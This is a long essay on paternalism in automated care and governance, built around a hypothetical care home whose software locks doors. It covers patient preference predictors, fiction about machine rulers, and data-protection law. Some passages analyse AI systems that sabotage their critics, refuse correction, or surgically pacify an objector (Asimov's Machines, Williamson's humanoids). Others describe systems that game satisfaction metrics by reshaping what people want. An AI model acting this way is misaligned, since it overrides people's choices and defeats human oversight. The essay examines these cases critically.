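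Bob's refusal works like an order that only he is entitled to give. His doctor may try to persuade him, but she can't override it by pointing out that obeying it is bad for him. Groll calls Bob's will "structurally decisive". Carl can't give such an order, so his surrogate (the person who decides for him) has to ask what would be good for him. Forcing the operation on him might be so distressing that it did more harm than good. This is especially likely with treatments such as dialysis, which need the patient's cooperation over a long time. Groll also thinks that having some control over his life may be good for Carl in itself. For these reasons, Carl's refusal might outweigh every other consideration, but it would still have to be weighed against them. Groll calls a will that decides the matter in this way "substantially decisive".

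The weight on liberty treats Mr Dunne like Carl. The weight measures how much he benefits from getting his way, and on an icy morning the other numbers might outweigh it. If he is competent, the company shouldn't do this calculation at all. It can warn him about the ice, and then he decides. Letting him choose the weights would be an improvement, but the formula could still overrule him if he later changed his mind.

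Even a system that perfectly anticipated what people want could still treat them paternalistically. In another of Groll's examples, Ernest is deeply in debt and his friend Sabina pays it down without considering whether he wants her to. Ernest happens to want this, but Groll thinks Sabina still shows a paternalistic attitude, because his wishes had nothing to do with what she did. Software could easily do the same. If it opened the door at four because retired bakers tend to sleep better that way, Mr Dunne would get what he wanted by luck.

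Groll's distinction makes it very important who counts as competent. A system that assessed competence would decide whose word was final, and it would be especially dangerous if it treated disagreement with its recommendations as a sign of incompetence. To guard against the same mistake by human assessors, England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids them to treat someone as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise.

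Some people would overrule competent adults too. In *Paternalism* (2012), Grill calls this hard paternalism when the choice is known to be voluntary enough to be the person's own. Sarah Conly defends a version of it in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people reason so badly about some things that governments should stop them from acting on their choices, for example by banning cigarettes. Most smokers say they regret having started, so a ban would arguably help them get what they want.

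Conly's argument is a good one about smoking, and few people feel insulted by seat-belt laws. But it works best when people are mistaken about how to achieve their own goals. The company can correct Mr Dunne if he has the odds of a fall wrong, but once he has them right, the argument gives it little reason to lock the door.

### When people need protection

The case for paternalism is much stronger for people who can't yet make a decision, or no longer can. A school that let an eight-year-old give up reading because she hated it would fail her, since she will later want many things she can't have without it. If software chose her exercises, it would be doing what teachers already do. But part of the reason for overruling her is that she will one day choose for herself. That reason doesn't support steering her towards one career, and it weakens as she grows up.

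Addiction is harder, because the same adult may want different things on different days. A man might ask a clinic on Monday to keep him away from drink, then demand on Friday to leave. Some casinos keep lists of gamblers who have asked to be turned away, and a casino that refuses one of them is enforcing that gambler's own decision. If a person never asked, someone could still argue that craving makes his choice to drink or gamble less than voluntary. But people who drink too much make plenty of other choices well, so at most this would justify interfering with their drinking, not running the rest of their day.

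People can also adapt their preferences to confinement. Goffman described inmates who built a fairly contented life out of what the institution allowed them. If a resident who has been behind a locked door for five years says she doesn't care for gardens, that is weak evidence that the lock does her no harm. It also doesn't justify forcing her outdoors. The company could unlock the door, offer to have someone walk with her, and see whether she feels the same after a few weeks.

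Deciding what is good for someone with dementia is often difficult because they have two sets of preferences. Miss Rowe was a vegetarian for fifty years because she thought it wrong to kill animals. She now has dementia and helps herself to her neighbour's sausages. Groll summarises Ronald Dworkin's view of such conflicts, along with two replies. Dworkin distinguished people's critical interests, in living by their own idea of a good life, from their experiential interests, in how life feels. He held that critical interests take priority, which suggests that the home should give Miss Rowe a vegetarian breakfast.

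Rebecca Dresser accepts Dworkin's distinction, but she thinks a patient's present pleasures can sometimes justify setting aside earlier instructions. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease are still competent about matters close to their basic well-being. In her view, the home should first find out whether Miss Rowe can still decide what she eats.

Catering software could act on one side's view in this dispute without anyone having thought about it. It would order sausages if it learned from what Miss Rowe picked up at meals, but beans if it followed the form her sister filled in when she arrived.

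### Best interests, substituted judgement and Article 12

People who decide for someone else usually follow one of two standards, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* sets out. Under the best-interests standard, they choose what would best promote the patient's overall well-being. Under substituted judgement, they choose what the patient would have chosen if able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to follow the answer. Someone who answers the question correctly still has to defend the moral claim.

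The two standards overlap in practice. English law uses the best-interests standard, but tells decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. In 2015 the judge Peter Jackson had to decide whether surgeons could amputate the foot of a 73-year-old man with a severe infection. Mr B, as the court called him, had a long-standing mental illness, heard the voices of angels, and was not competent to decide. He fiercely opposed the operation, though he would probably die without it. Jackson visited him in hospital and ruled that amputating against his wishes was not in his best interests, so Mr B's will was, in Groll's terms, substantially decisive.

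Many disability campaigners think this still gives other people too much power. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires measures affecting it to respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty read this to mean that states must stop letting others decide for disabled adults and instead provide systems that help them decide for themselves. On this reading, if real efforts fail to establish what a person wants, those supporting her should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests.

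Several governments reject this reading. Canada, for example, reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances when it ratified the convention. The committee's view is attractive for people who can decide with help, because their own will still determines the decision. But when a patient is in a coma, someone else has to reach the "best interpretation" of her will, which looks a lot like substituted judgement.

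Article 12 requires the home to respect both a person's will and their preferences, but the two can conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that "will" means someone's deep and fairly stable values, and "preferences" the wishes they express at the moment. On this reading, Miss Rowe's will is to eat no meat, but her preference is for sausages.

The difference between helping someone decide and deciding for them also applies to software. A program would help Miss Rowe choose by reading the menu aloud, showing her pictures of the dishes and reminding her that she used to be a vegetarian, but it would be choosing for her if it ordered her breakfast from a profile.

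### Predicting what a patient would want

If a patient can't decide even with help, it matters what she would have wanted. Most people leave no advance directive, a document saying how they want to be treated if they lose the capacity to decide, and relatives are not very good at judging what a patient would have wanted. A 2006 review, cited in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), found that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says surrogates do no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with that review.

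In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in traits such as age, religion and education, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. Critics objected that respecting a patient means attending to her own values, not those of people like her. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a language model, the P4, trained on material by or about the patient herself, such as emails, medical records and interviews.

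In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their critics but acknowledge that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype of their own. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, describes the nearest thing to such a prototype, a program by Georg Starke and colleagues that uses other machine-learning methods. Starke's team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built three models, one using only demographic data, one using data likely to be in medical records, and one using richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, reaching up to 70.6%.

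This result is promising, but it covers only one question, and guessing does fairly well on questions with two answers. For example, if 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

Earp and colleagues hope for something like 85% accuracy, which they say would be much better than most human surrogates. They take the figure from a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people whom an AI had interviewed. The study calculated it by dividing the share of answers the models got right by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a similar project in which models got 71.7% of answers right, which came to about 87.7% of people's own consistency. A score of 85% on this measure can therefore mean being right about 70% of the time, which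 is much closer to relatives' accuracy, although the studies asked different questions.

It is also unclear how well language models learn what is distinctive about one person's preferences. According to *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, earlier work suggested that models such as GPT-4 can predict average patients' choices with about 70% accuracy, but left it unclear whether they can predict the choices of individuals who differ from the average. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this with decisions about who should receive a transplant. Showing the models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right about 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in the other, so the decisions contained information that the language models failed to use.

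Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 adds nothing useful whether or not a patient's emails reveal what she wanted. If they do, her family can read them and see when she wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking. If they don't, the P4 will still produce an answer, based on patterns in the general population. It might infer from a taste for Chinese takeaways and horror films that she would refuse life support. Worse, it might write this in her own style, and her family couldn't tell that the answer was a guess. Marchegiani would rather have software search the patient's records and show the family her own words, with the date and context.

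Her proposal seems better than the P4 for a patient who once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator. But the dilemma leaves out evidence that is informative only when several pieces are considered together. None of the 20 transplant decisions included a stated principle, and a relative who read them might not have seen the pattern the neural network found. A predictor could still be useful in such cases, provided it showed what evidence it had used and indicated when it had too little.

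Accuracy might also vary between patients. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients, so a program trained on them could do worst for the people whom doctors have listened to least. People also change their minds. In a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict. These changes are a problem for relatives and advance directives as well.

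A philosophical objection concerns what the P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with one of their critics that it should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient who would have refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. Giving him the drugs once he is unconscious seems right. But this is Berlin's distinction between what someone would actually choose and what his real self wants, and a program would be making it. Having the program report both predictions would be less risky, because the family could see where they differed and decide whether the fear of needles should count.

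Earp and colleagues want families and clinicians to remain responsible for the decision, and they limit the P4 to patients who have lost capacity, which is essential. Even if a program could predict Mr Dunne's answers with 99% accuracy, its prediction that he would agree to the lock would not be his agreement, and the company can ask him.

### Preferences that the system helped to create

Some commentators have suggested that a P4 could fill in people's advance directives while they are still able to check them. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea, which would let patients correct the program's mistakes. But a patient who reads forty plausible answers will probably approve most of them, including a few on subjects he had never considered. The approved answers then become the record of his wishes, and testing the program against that record will make it look accurate because the program wrote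 the answers.

The same can happen to people's views about how to live. Suppose that before the software came to Marsh Lane, its residents gave safety an average weight of 0.4 and split the rest equally between liberty and company. By those weights, open doors would have won by 7.5 to 6. The company locks the doors anyway. Two years later, some residents have lost the habit of going out, others have grown nervous of the step, and the newest have never used the garden. A survey finds that they now give safety an average weight of 0.65, so locked doors win by 7.25 to about 6.9.

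The company can now truthfully say that its policy follows the residents' values. But if it had kept the doors open, the residents might still give safety a weight of 0.4, and that policy would have followed their values too. The company could therefore justify either policy by preferences that the policy itself had produced.

A system can change what people want without anyone intending it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a program rewarded for getting people to click on articles can do better by changing what they like, so that their clicks become easier to predict. A scheduling system rewarded for residents' satisfaction could similarly score higher if residents came to expect less.

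Desire theories are the most vulnerable to this circularity, because a system that changes what people want also changes what counts as good for them. Hedonism has a similar problem, since an operator can raise people's pleasure by altering the people instead of their lives, as Jack Williamson's fictional humanoids do when they drug the unhappy. An objective-list theory avoids the circle, because friendship stays on the list even if everyone has stopped wanting it. But the list may be wrong, and on such a theory the residents' objections would not be enough to show it.

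Shaping people's preferences is not always wrong. Teachers do it routinely, and someone whose friend dragged her to the opera may be grateful twenty years later. One test is whether the person would keep the preference if she knew how she came to have it. The opera lover probably would, but a resident might not keep her fear of the garden step if she learned that the company had let the fear grow because locked doors reduced staff costs. This test is less reliable when a system has shaped someone thoroughly, because it might have shaped her answer too.

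Evidence that the system did not produce would therefore help. Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Marsh Lane could open the doors for three months and then ask the residents which arrangement they preferred, or compare them with people in a similar home that had never locked its doors. It could also ask new residents how they lived before they arrived. Mr Dunne had been getting up at four for decades before any software tracked his sleep. This kind of evidence will be harder to find for later generations if software has arranged their days since school.

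## What do stories about machines that rule for people's good show?

Nobody has yet lived a whole life arranged by software, so there is no one to ask whether such a life is worth having. But for more than a century, writers have imagined people who live this way. Their stories can serve as thought experiments, which are invented cases, like Marsh Lane, that test a principle. The writer keeps some things fixed, changes others, and leads the reader towards a conclusion that may not follow.

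### Losing the means to object

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagines a future in which everyone lives alone underground in an identical room. Buttons bring food, music, a bath, a bed or a doctor. Vashti knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets any of them. Her son Kuno wants to see the surface of the earth. Anyone may visit it with a permit and a respirator, but Kuno finds his own way out. The Central Committee threatens him with "Homelessness", which means being put out in the open air to die.

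Forster's characters stay comfortable for most of the story while they gradually lose the ability to judge the Machine. When Vashti's music develops a gasping sound, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but it accepts no personal complaints, so hers would have to go through the Mending Apparatus committee itself. That committee won't tell her whether anyone else has complained. In time she hears the gasps as part of the melody, and other people get used to stinking bath water. Nobody alive understands the whole Machine any more. When beds stop arriving, the committee admits that the mending apparatus itself needs mending. Eventually the whole Machine fails and the city's people die.

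The collapse in the story shows less than the slower decline. Forster could have given the Machine a better repair system, and Vashti would have gone on lecturing. The decline is more instructive because people have a reason to accept each step. Few of them want to go outside, so hardly anyone minds when respirators are no longer available. Some lecturers object, until they find they can put together a lecture on the sea from other people's lectures. When Kuno reports that he saw a woman living on the surface, his mother decides he is mad, since no lecturer has ever mentioned such people and almost everything she knows about the world has come to her through the Machine.

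It is less clear from Forster's story that comfort alone would do this to people, because the authorities also breed the population to be docile. They kill infants who look likely to grow up strong, and they won't let Kuno become a father because he is the wrong type.

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), machines remove their critics on purpose, whereas Vashti's society loses its critics mostly by drifting. In 2052, supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy so well that war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small faults appear. The LitCharts guide to *I, Robot* lists a canal in Mexico that is two months late, a shortfall at the Almadén mercury mines, and a hydroponics plant that is laying people off. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are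 ignoring the Machines' instructions.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks instead that the Machines expected to be disobeyed and deliberately produced the faults so that their opponents would lose their positions. The First Law forbids Asimov's robots to harm a human being. Calvin thinks the Machines have extended it into a duty to humanity as a whole, which allows them to do a little harm to a few people. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests it may be wonderful, since people can now avoid every conflict.

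Officially the Machines only advise, and an executive may ignore them. But they predict who will ignore them and allow for it in their next instructions, so ignoring them changes nothing. Calvin also argues that humanity never controlled its own future, because it was always at the mercy of wars and economic forces it didn't understand. Her argument is strong on results, since a lost job is a small harm compared with war, but weaker on authority, because the Machines, unlike a recession, choose their victims for their opinions, and those who lose their jobs never learn why.

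Calvin's confidence is also harder to justify than it looks. She trusts the Machines because no robot can break the First Law, and Asimov can guarantee that because he is the author. Byerley can observe only the faults, and he would see the same ones if the Machines were sabotaging their critics to protect themselves. On Raz's theory, people must be able to find out that an authority helps them act on the reasons that apply to them, but even Byerley, the head of the world government, has to take Calvin's word for it.

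### When unhappiness counts as a fault

Asimov's Machines do as little harm as they can, but the humanoids, the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), try to allow none at all. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They open a shop in a small town where a man named Underhill makes a poor living selling clumsier robots. The next morning a humanoid comes to his office and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for their service. It tells him he may consult his lawyer but has "no choice, really".

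It is right, though nobody has threatened him. The humanoids offer every household a free trial, and most people gladly accept. Underhill's customers want refunds, one of his salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him he needn't work, and the bank refuses him another loan. Together, these people's free choices leave Underhill unable to refuse the humanoids. So an operator who shows that most people welcomed a system has not shown that the rest could refuse it.

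When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid helping the police stops him. It explains, without punishing him, that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that nobody will need police once the humanoids supervise everyone completely. The humanoids soon take away his tools, and his daughter gives up music because she will never play as well as they do.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. He had seen a terrible war and wanted machines that would protect people from one another. He made sure that no human could tamper with their controls, which prevents him from correcting them. After he fails to destroy them, they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill hurriedly assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy too and needs no operation. He ends up sitting with his hands folded, an image that Galaxy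 Press, a publisher of pulp fiction, reads as showing that resistance is futile.

Williamson makes the humanoids sincere and extremely competent, and changes only how far their protection extends. The story shows that sincere and competent care can be monstrous. Underhill's last statement is the most useful part, because once people know that complaining leads to an operation, their reports of happiness are worthless, and the humanoids have destroyed the evidence that might have shown them their mistake. Something milder could happen at Marsh Lane if the system responded to complaints by recommending a sedative, since the complaints would stop and the company would record an improvement.

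The story doesn't show that every instruction to look after people must end this way. The humanoids' directive tells them to obey people, but guarding people from harm always takes priority. Reversing these priorities would let Underhill send them away, but it would also let a general send them to war, which is what Sledge feared. A more careful directive might let people put themselves at risk but forbid them to endanger others, as Mill recommended. Williamson gives no reason to think machines couldn't follow such a rule.

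Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, uses the story to illustrate how science fiction writers comment on one another's work. The story may well be a comment on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, since they were published a few years earlier and also rank preventing harm above obeying orders.

### A machine ruler that people can leave

The strongest example in favour of rule by machines is the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes some thirty trillion people who live mostly in huge artificial habitats and on starships. Artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and many of the habitats. Nobody has to work, people live for three and a half to four centuries, and they can switch off pain.

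The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop being invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. Anyone can propose a vote on anything, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, may vote. A supervising machine then usually carries out the decision. When the Culture had to decide whether to fight a war, its ships and habitats voted separately, and the minority that opposed it broke away.

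Individuals can leave as well. They lose access to the Culture's technology, and its diplomatic service keeps them from arriving in a poorer civilisation with too great an advantage over the people there. This is hard for someone used to such a life, but the Culture is only withdrawing what it used to supply, not punishing them for leaving. Vashti has no comparable option once the respirators are gone, and Underhill has nowhere to escape to, since the humanoids have already followed Sledge across 109 light-years.

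Banks also suggests how a society might learn of a problem without anyone defining what is good for people. In the Culture, a person can change sex over about a year. If life were better for men, more people would become men, and the imbalance would last until the society did something about it. If most people chose to spend their time drugged, that would show that ordinary life had become unappealing. But such a signal only helps if somebody acts on it, and drugs might also make people too contented to want change.

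Banks's essay gives some reasons for doubt. He writes that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to suggestions. A passenger's vote therefore counts only as long as the ship is willing to honour it. This puts the passenger in much the same position as the kindly master's slave, although the passenger can leave. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, but suggests that the Culture may itself provide grounds for criticising it.

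Most citizens also never chose the Culture. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) recalls a friend who explained it by comparing it to the street dogs of Thailand, which revert to a single type within a couple of generations, whatever their original breed. A way of life might spread like that because people find it hard to resist, but that would not give it a right to rule them.

The Culture combines exit, voting and abundance, so it is hard to tell which of them makes the Minds' rule acceptable. One way to find out is to imagine removing them one at a time. Without voting, the Culture would be like an excellent hotel, and nobody thinks a hotel wrongs its guests by not letting them vote on the breakfast menu. If people could vote but never leave, they might be in Mr Dunne's position when thirty-nine neighbours outvote him about the garden door. The freedom to leave seems to matter more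 than voting for adults who can use it, but it does much less for a child or for someone who would need care wherever he went.

Banks has another advantage as the author. He admits that his humanoids seem to show no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry, and people like that might do well under almost any government.

### The same machines under different rules

Marshall Brain's short novel *Manna* (2003) comes closer to a controlled comparison. The robots' takeover begins in 2010 at a Burger-G restaurant in North Carolina, where a program called Manna directs the staff through headsets, one small task at a time. Other employers adopt it, machines eventually take most of the jobs, and the United States houses the unemployed in cheap blocks that they aren't allowed to leave. The narrator gets out by joining the Australia Project, a society whose members own the robots together.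 One member tells him that in America "Robots control the humans, rather than vice versa."

Brain keeps the technology much the same, changes who owns it, and concludes that ownership decides whether automation frees people or imprisons them. But his two societies differ in more than ownership. The Australians belong to a community designed for the purpose, while the Americans have inherited a country full of old conflicts. The novel can show only that the same machines are compatible with two very different societies. That is enough to answer someone who says that automated management is bound to be oppressive, or bound to make everybody better off.

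Brain seems less interested in power than in wealth. In Australia the narrator has a device called Vertebrane implanted to connect him to the network. When he wakes up he notices no difference, and learns that it "defaults to pass-through mode". Somebody can change that default. Burger-G workers could take off their headsets at the end of a shift, but the narrator now has a machine between his brain and the world, and he owns only one share in it among a great many. Common ownership gives him a better claim to what the robots produce than to control over what they do to him.

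The film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, also changes too many things at once. In Los Angeles in 2029, lawmakers have voted to let an AI court try people for violent crimes. Chris Raven, a detective who championed the court, wakes up shackled to a chair, accused of murdering his wife. He has ninety minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge called Maddox. According to Michigan Public (2026), the chair will kill him if Maddox finds him guilty.

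This would be just as frightening with a human judge. The accused has to prove his innocence within an hour and a half, and an execution on the spot leaves no time for an appeal. To learn anything about AI judges, one would have to keep the ordinary rules of a trial and replace only the judge. Ng (2026) points out in *Mercy (2026)* that Raven can search all the evidence the authorities have collected, which makes him better off in this respect than many real defendants.

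The film includes one good test of consent: Raven supported the court while other people were in the chair, and then he was put in it himself. Lawmakers and voters who authorise a risk score or a prison timetable are often in his earlier position, since few of them expect to be subject to it.

Audiences liked *Mercy* far more than critics did. Rotten Tomatoes' *Mercy* page gives it 25% from 182 reviews and 82% from more than a thousand verified viewers. Many of the critics' objections were to the film-making. Bahr, reviewing it for the Associated Press, found that the clock on the screen mainly reminded her how much of the film was left. Loud and Clear Reviews' *Mercy (2026) Movie Review* makes a complaint more relevant to this report, that the film is about letting machines decide people's fate but never examines the idea.

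### The stories compared

| Story | Competence | Benevolence | Consent | Freedom to leave | Who defines welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | High, then failing | Looks after people's comfort, but kills strong infants | Born into it | With a permit at first, later none | The Central Committee, through its handbook |
| "With Folded Hands" | Almost perfect | Sincere | Most accept a free trial, but nobody can refuse | None | The humanoids |
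| "The Evitable Conflict" | Very high | Towards humanity, not towards each person | Nobody agreed to the removal of opponents | None | The Machines |
| The Culture | Very high | High | Frequent votes, though most are born into it | Yes, at the cost of its technology | Mostly each person |
| *Manna*, America | High | Serves the owners | Workers take the job because they need it | None from the housing blocks | The owners |
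| *Manna*, Australia | High | Serves the members | People join | Hardly discussed | Mostly each member, within shared rules |
| *Mercy* | Supposedly very high | Meant to protect the public | Lawmakers voted for it, the accused did not | None | Not at issue, since the court decides guilt |

Competence hardly distinguishes the good societies from the bad ones. Freedom to leave and control over one's own welfare seem to distinguish them much better. This pattern reflects only what a handful of authors believed, since novelists choose how their societies turn out, and Banks could have written a novel in which everyone was free to leave and still miserable.

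The writers weren't working independently either. In *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, Glenn (2019) describes "The Machine Stops" as a retort to the technocratic society in H. G. Wells's *When the Sleeper Wakes*. If Stoddard is right about science fiction in general, many such stories are replies to earlier ones, and seven frightening stories about machines may express a single worry that writers took from one another.

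### What an author can prove by inventing a case

An author can choose any outcome, so a story can't show that the outcome is likely. *Manna*, for example, is not evidence that AI managers will be harsh. The AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a real shop excused an employee's lateness for months.

A story can still refute a principle that claims to cover every possible case. Suppose someone holds that people have no reasonable complaint against a ruler who competently and sincerely makes them happy. The humanoids operate on Sledge to make him happy, and afterward he is. If they have nevertheless wronged him terribly, the principle is false, even though no humanoid has ever existed.

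The Culture is likewise a counterexample to the principle that no machine could ever rule people acceptably. It doesn't weaken the claim that rulers whom nobody can remove usually abuse their power, because that claim allows for exceptions and the Culture is fictional.

Someone who wants to keep a principle can dispute the counterexample by arguing that the case is impossible or that it doesn't meet the principle's conditions. For example, he could say that Sledge isn't really happy because his happiness depends on a false belief. A hedonist can't say this, since the false belief doesn't make Sledge feel any worse. The hedonist has to accept either that the operation was good for Sledge or that more than a person's welfare matters in how others treat him. The second option is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that making people happy is enough.

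He could also doubt the reader's reaction, which is often the best reply to a story because authors work hard to produce that reaction. On his first page Forster describes Vashti as a "swaddled lump of flesh" with a face as white as a fungus, and he makes the machines that drag Kuno underground look like long white worms. Williamson gives his humanoids blind steel eyes, while Banks is very funny. Described plainly, Vashti is a woman with weak muscles who gives popular lectures from home and has thousands of friends. That life sounds much less horrible, and some people would choose it. But even in a plain retelling, her complaint about the music gets no result, so that objection doesn't depend on Forster's prose.

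### Do these stories mislead people about AI?

Some critics think the stories do more harm than good to debates about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people cite films such as *The Matrix* as if they were precedents. Even people who say they don't believe such a film start from it and discuss how far the future will differ. But writers invented the events in these films, usually because they were exciting.

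In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "good-story bias", the tendency to overestimate the chance of outcomes that would make a good story and neglect dull ones. A Royal Society report, *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018), argued that popular stories focus on human-like machines and on extreme hopes or fears, and that this can distort public debate.

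This criticism seems right about institutions. Raven can see Judge Maddox's face and argue with her. Gene Lokken's family argued with an insurer over a predicted discharge date, and a detained immigrant in New York could hardly have guessed that a program had stopped recommending release. Someone who learned about machine rule from films would look for a cold voice on a screen and miss a number in a settings menu, such as a safety weight of 0.7, which is hard to make a film about.

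Admirers of these stories sometimes make a different mistake by praising them for coming true. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* finds an unsettling resemblance between Forster's world and our own, and Forster did anticipate video calls and lectures to an audience at home. But readers have mostly forgotten the stories that guessed wrong, and predicting video calls doesn't mean Forster was right about their effects.

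The best defence of the stories is that people can't assess a possibility that hasn't occurred to them. March-Russel argues in *When the Machine Stops* that Forster was writing partly about our shrinking ability to imagine and share an alternative reality. Vashti can't take Kuno's account of the surface seriously because she has never pictured anyone living there. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to someone who takes only a possibility from a story and then looks elsewhere for evidence of how likely it is.

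An inspector at Marsh Lane could use "With Folded Hands" in that way. Even if she doesn't believe that anything like a humanoid will ever exist, she could ask what the system does when a resident says she is unhappy. She could go through the past year's complaints and check what changed for each resident afterwards, whether the timetable, the medication, or only the number of complaints.

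## What rights do people under an automated system have?

An inspector can go through the complaints at Marsh Lane only if a law lets her in. The company may owe Mr Dunne an explanation even if the law doesn't require one, as Vredenburgh and Lazar argue, but he can force the company to give it only if he has a legal right to it. In December 2026, people's rights depended on where they lived and on whether they were workers, prisoners, pupils or residents.

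### The rights that people keep

The governor of Albany prison in England stopped a letter that a prisoner named Honey had written to his solicitors. Honey then wrote an application asking the High Court to punish the governor for contempt, and the governor stopped the application too. In *Raymond v Honey* (1982), the House of Lords held that stopping the application was a contempt of court. Lord Wilberforce said that a prisoner keeps all civil rights "which are not taken away expressly or by necessary implication". The governor had relied on the prison rules, but Parliament had never authorised rules that kept prisoners from the courts.

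People in an institution keep every right that its purpose does not require them to lose. A prison has to hold people, so they lose the freedom to leave, but it can hold them without blocking their letters to a court. The institution has to justify each loss. New software doesn't change what a prison is for, so the prison can't use it to take away a right that the governor couldn't have taken away.

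The principle is easier to apply outside prison. The US Supreme Court held in *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969) that pupils keep their constitutional rights at school, and nobody loses any rights merely by moving into a care home. An English care home may not detain a competent resident for his own safety. If every door at Marsh Lane is locked at four in the morning and nobody will let Mr Dunne out when he asks, the company may be imprisoning him unlawfully, and he wouldn't need a law about AI to challenge it.

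Courts differ on how strictly to apply the principle. In the United States, since *Turner v. Safley* (1987), a prison rule may limit most constitutional rights if it is reasonably related to a legitimate prison aim, which is much easier to show than necessity. The principle also only helps people who know they have lost something. Honey knew the governor had stopped his letter, but a detained immigrant had no easy way to learn the risk program had changed.

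### Decisions that a machine makes alone

The main European law on these rights is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. It must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them.

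The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The system at Marsh Lane uses health data. If the home were in the EU and locking a man indoors counted as a significant effect, Mr Dunne's signature on admission papers that didn't mention the system would not be enough.

An operator might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument after a lender refused a loan to a woman SCHUFA had scored. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain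 the score, even though it could and the lender could not.

The ruling is not binding in the United States, but its reasoning fits the nH Predict tool well. If case managers had as little room to depart from the tool's forecasts as STAT reported, the forecast was close to being the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to cut off drivers was little more than symbolic.

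In a 2025 case about a customer who was refused a phone contract costing ten euros a month, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A formula alone isn't enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

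In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The campaign network EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and human intervention might become a formality. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the change. The Council has since agreed its position, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until the Parliament has one too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged until those talks finish.

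Britain has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they inform people and let them object, reach a human and contest the result. The older restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records, so they could still help Mr Dunne if Marsh Lane is in England.

### Couriers, drivers and a missed deadline

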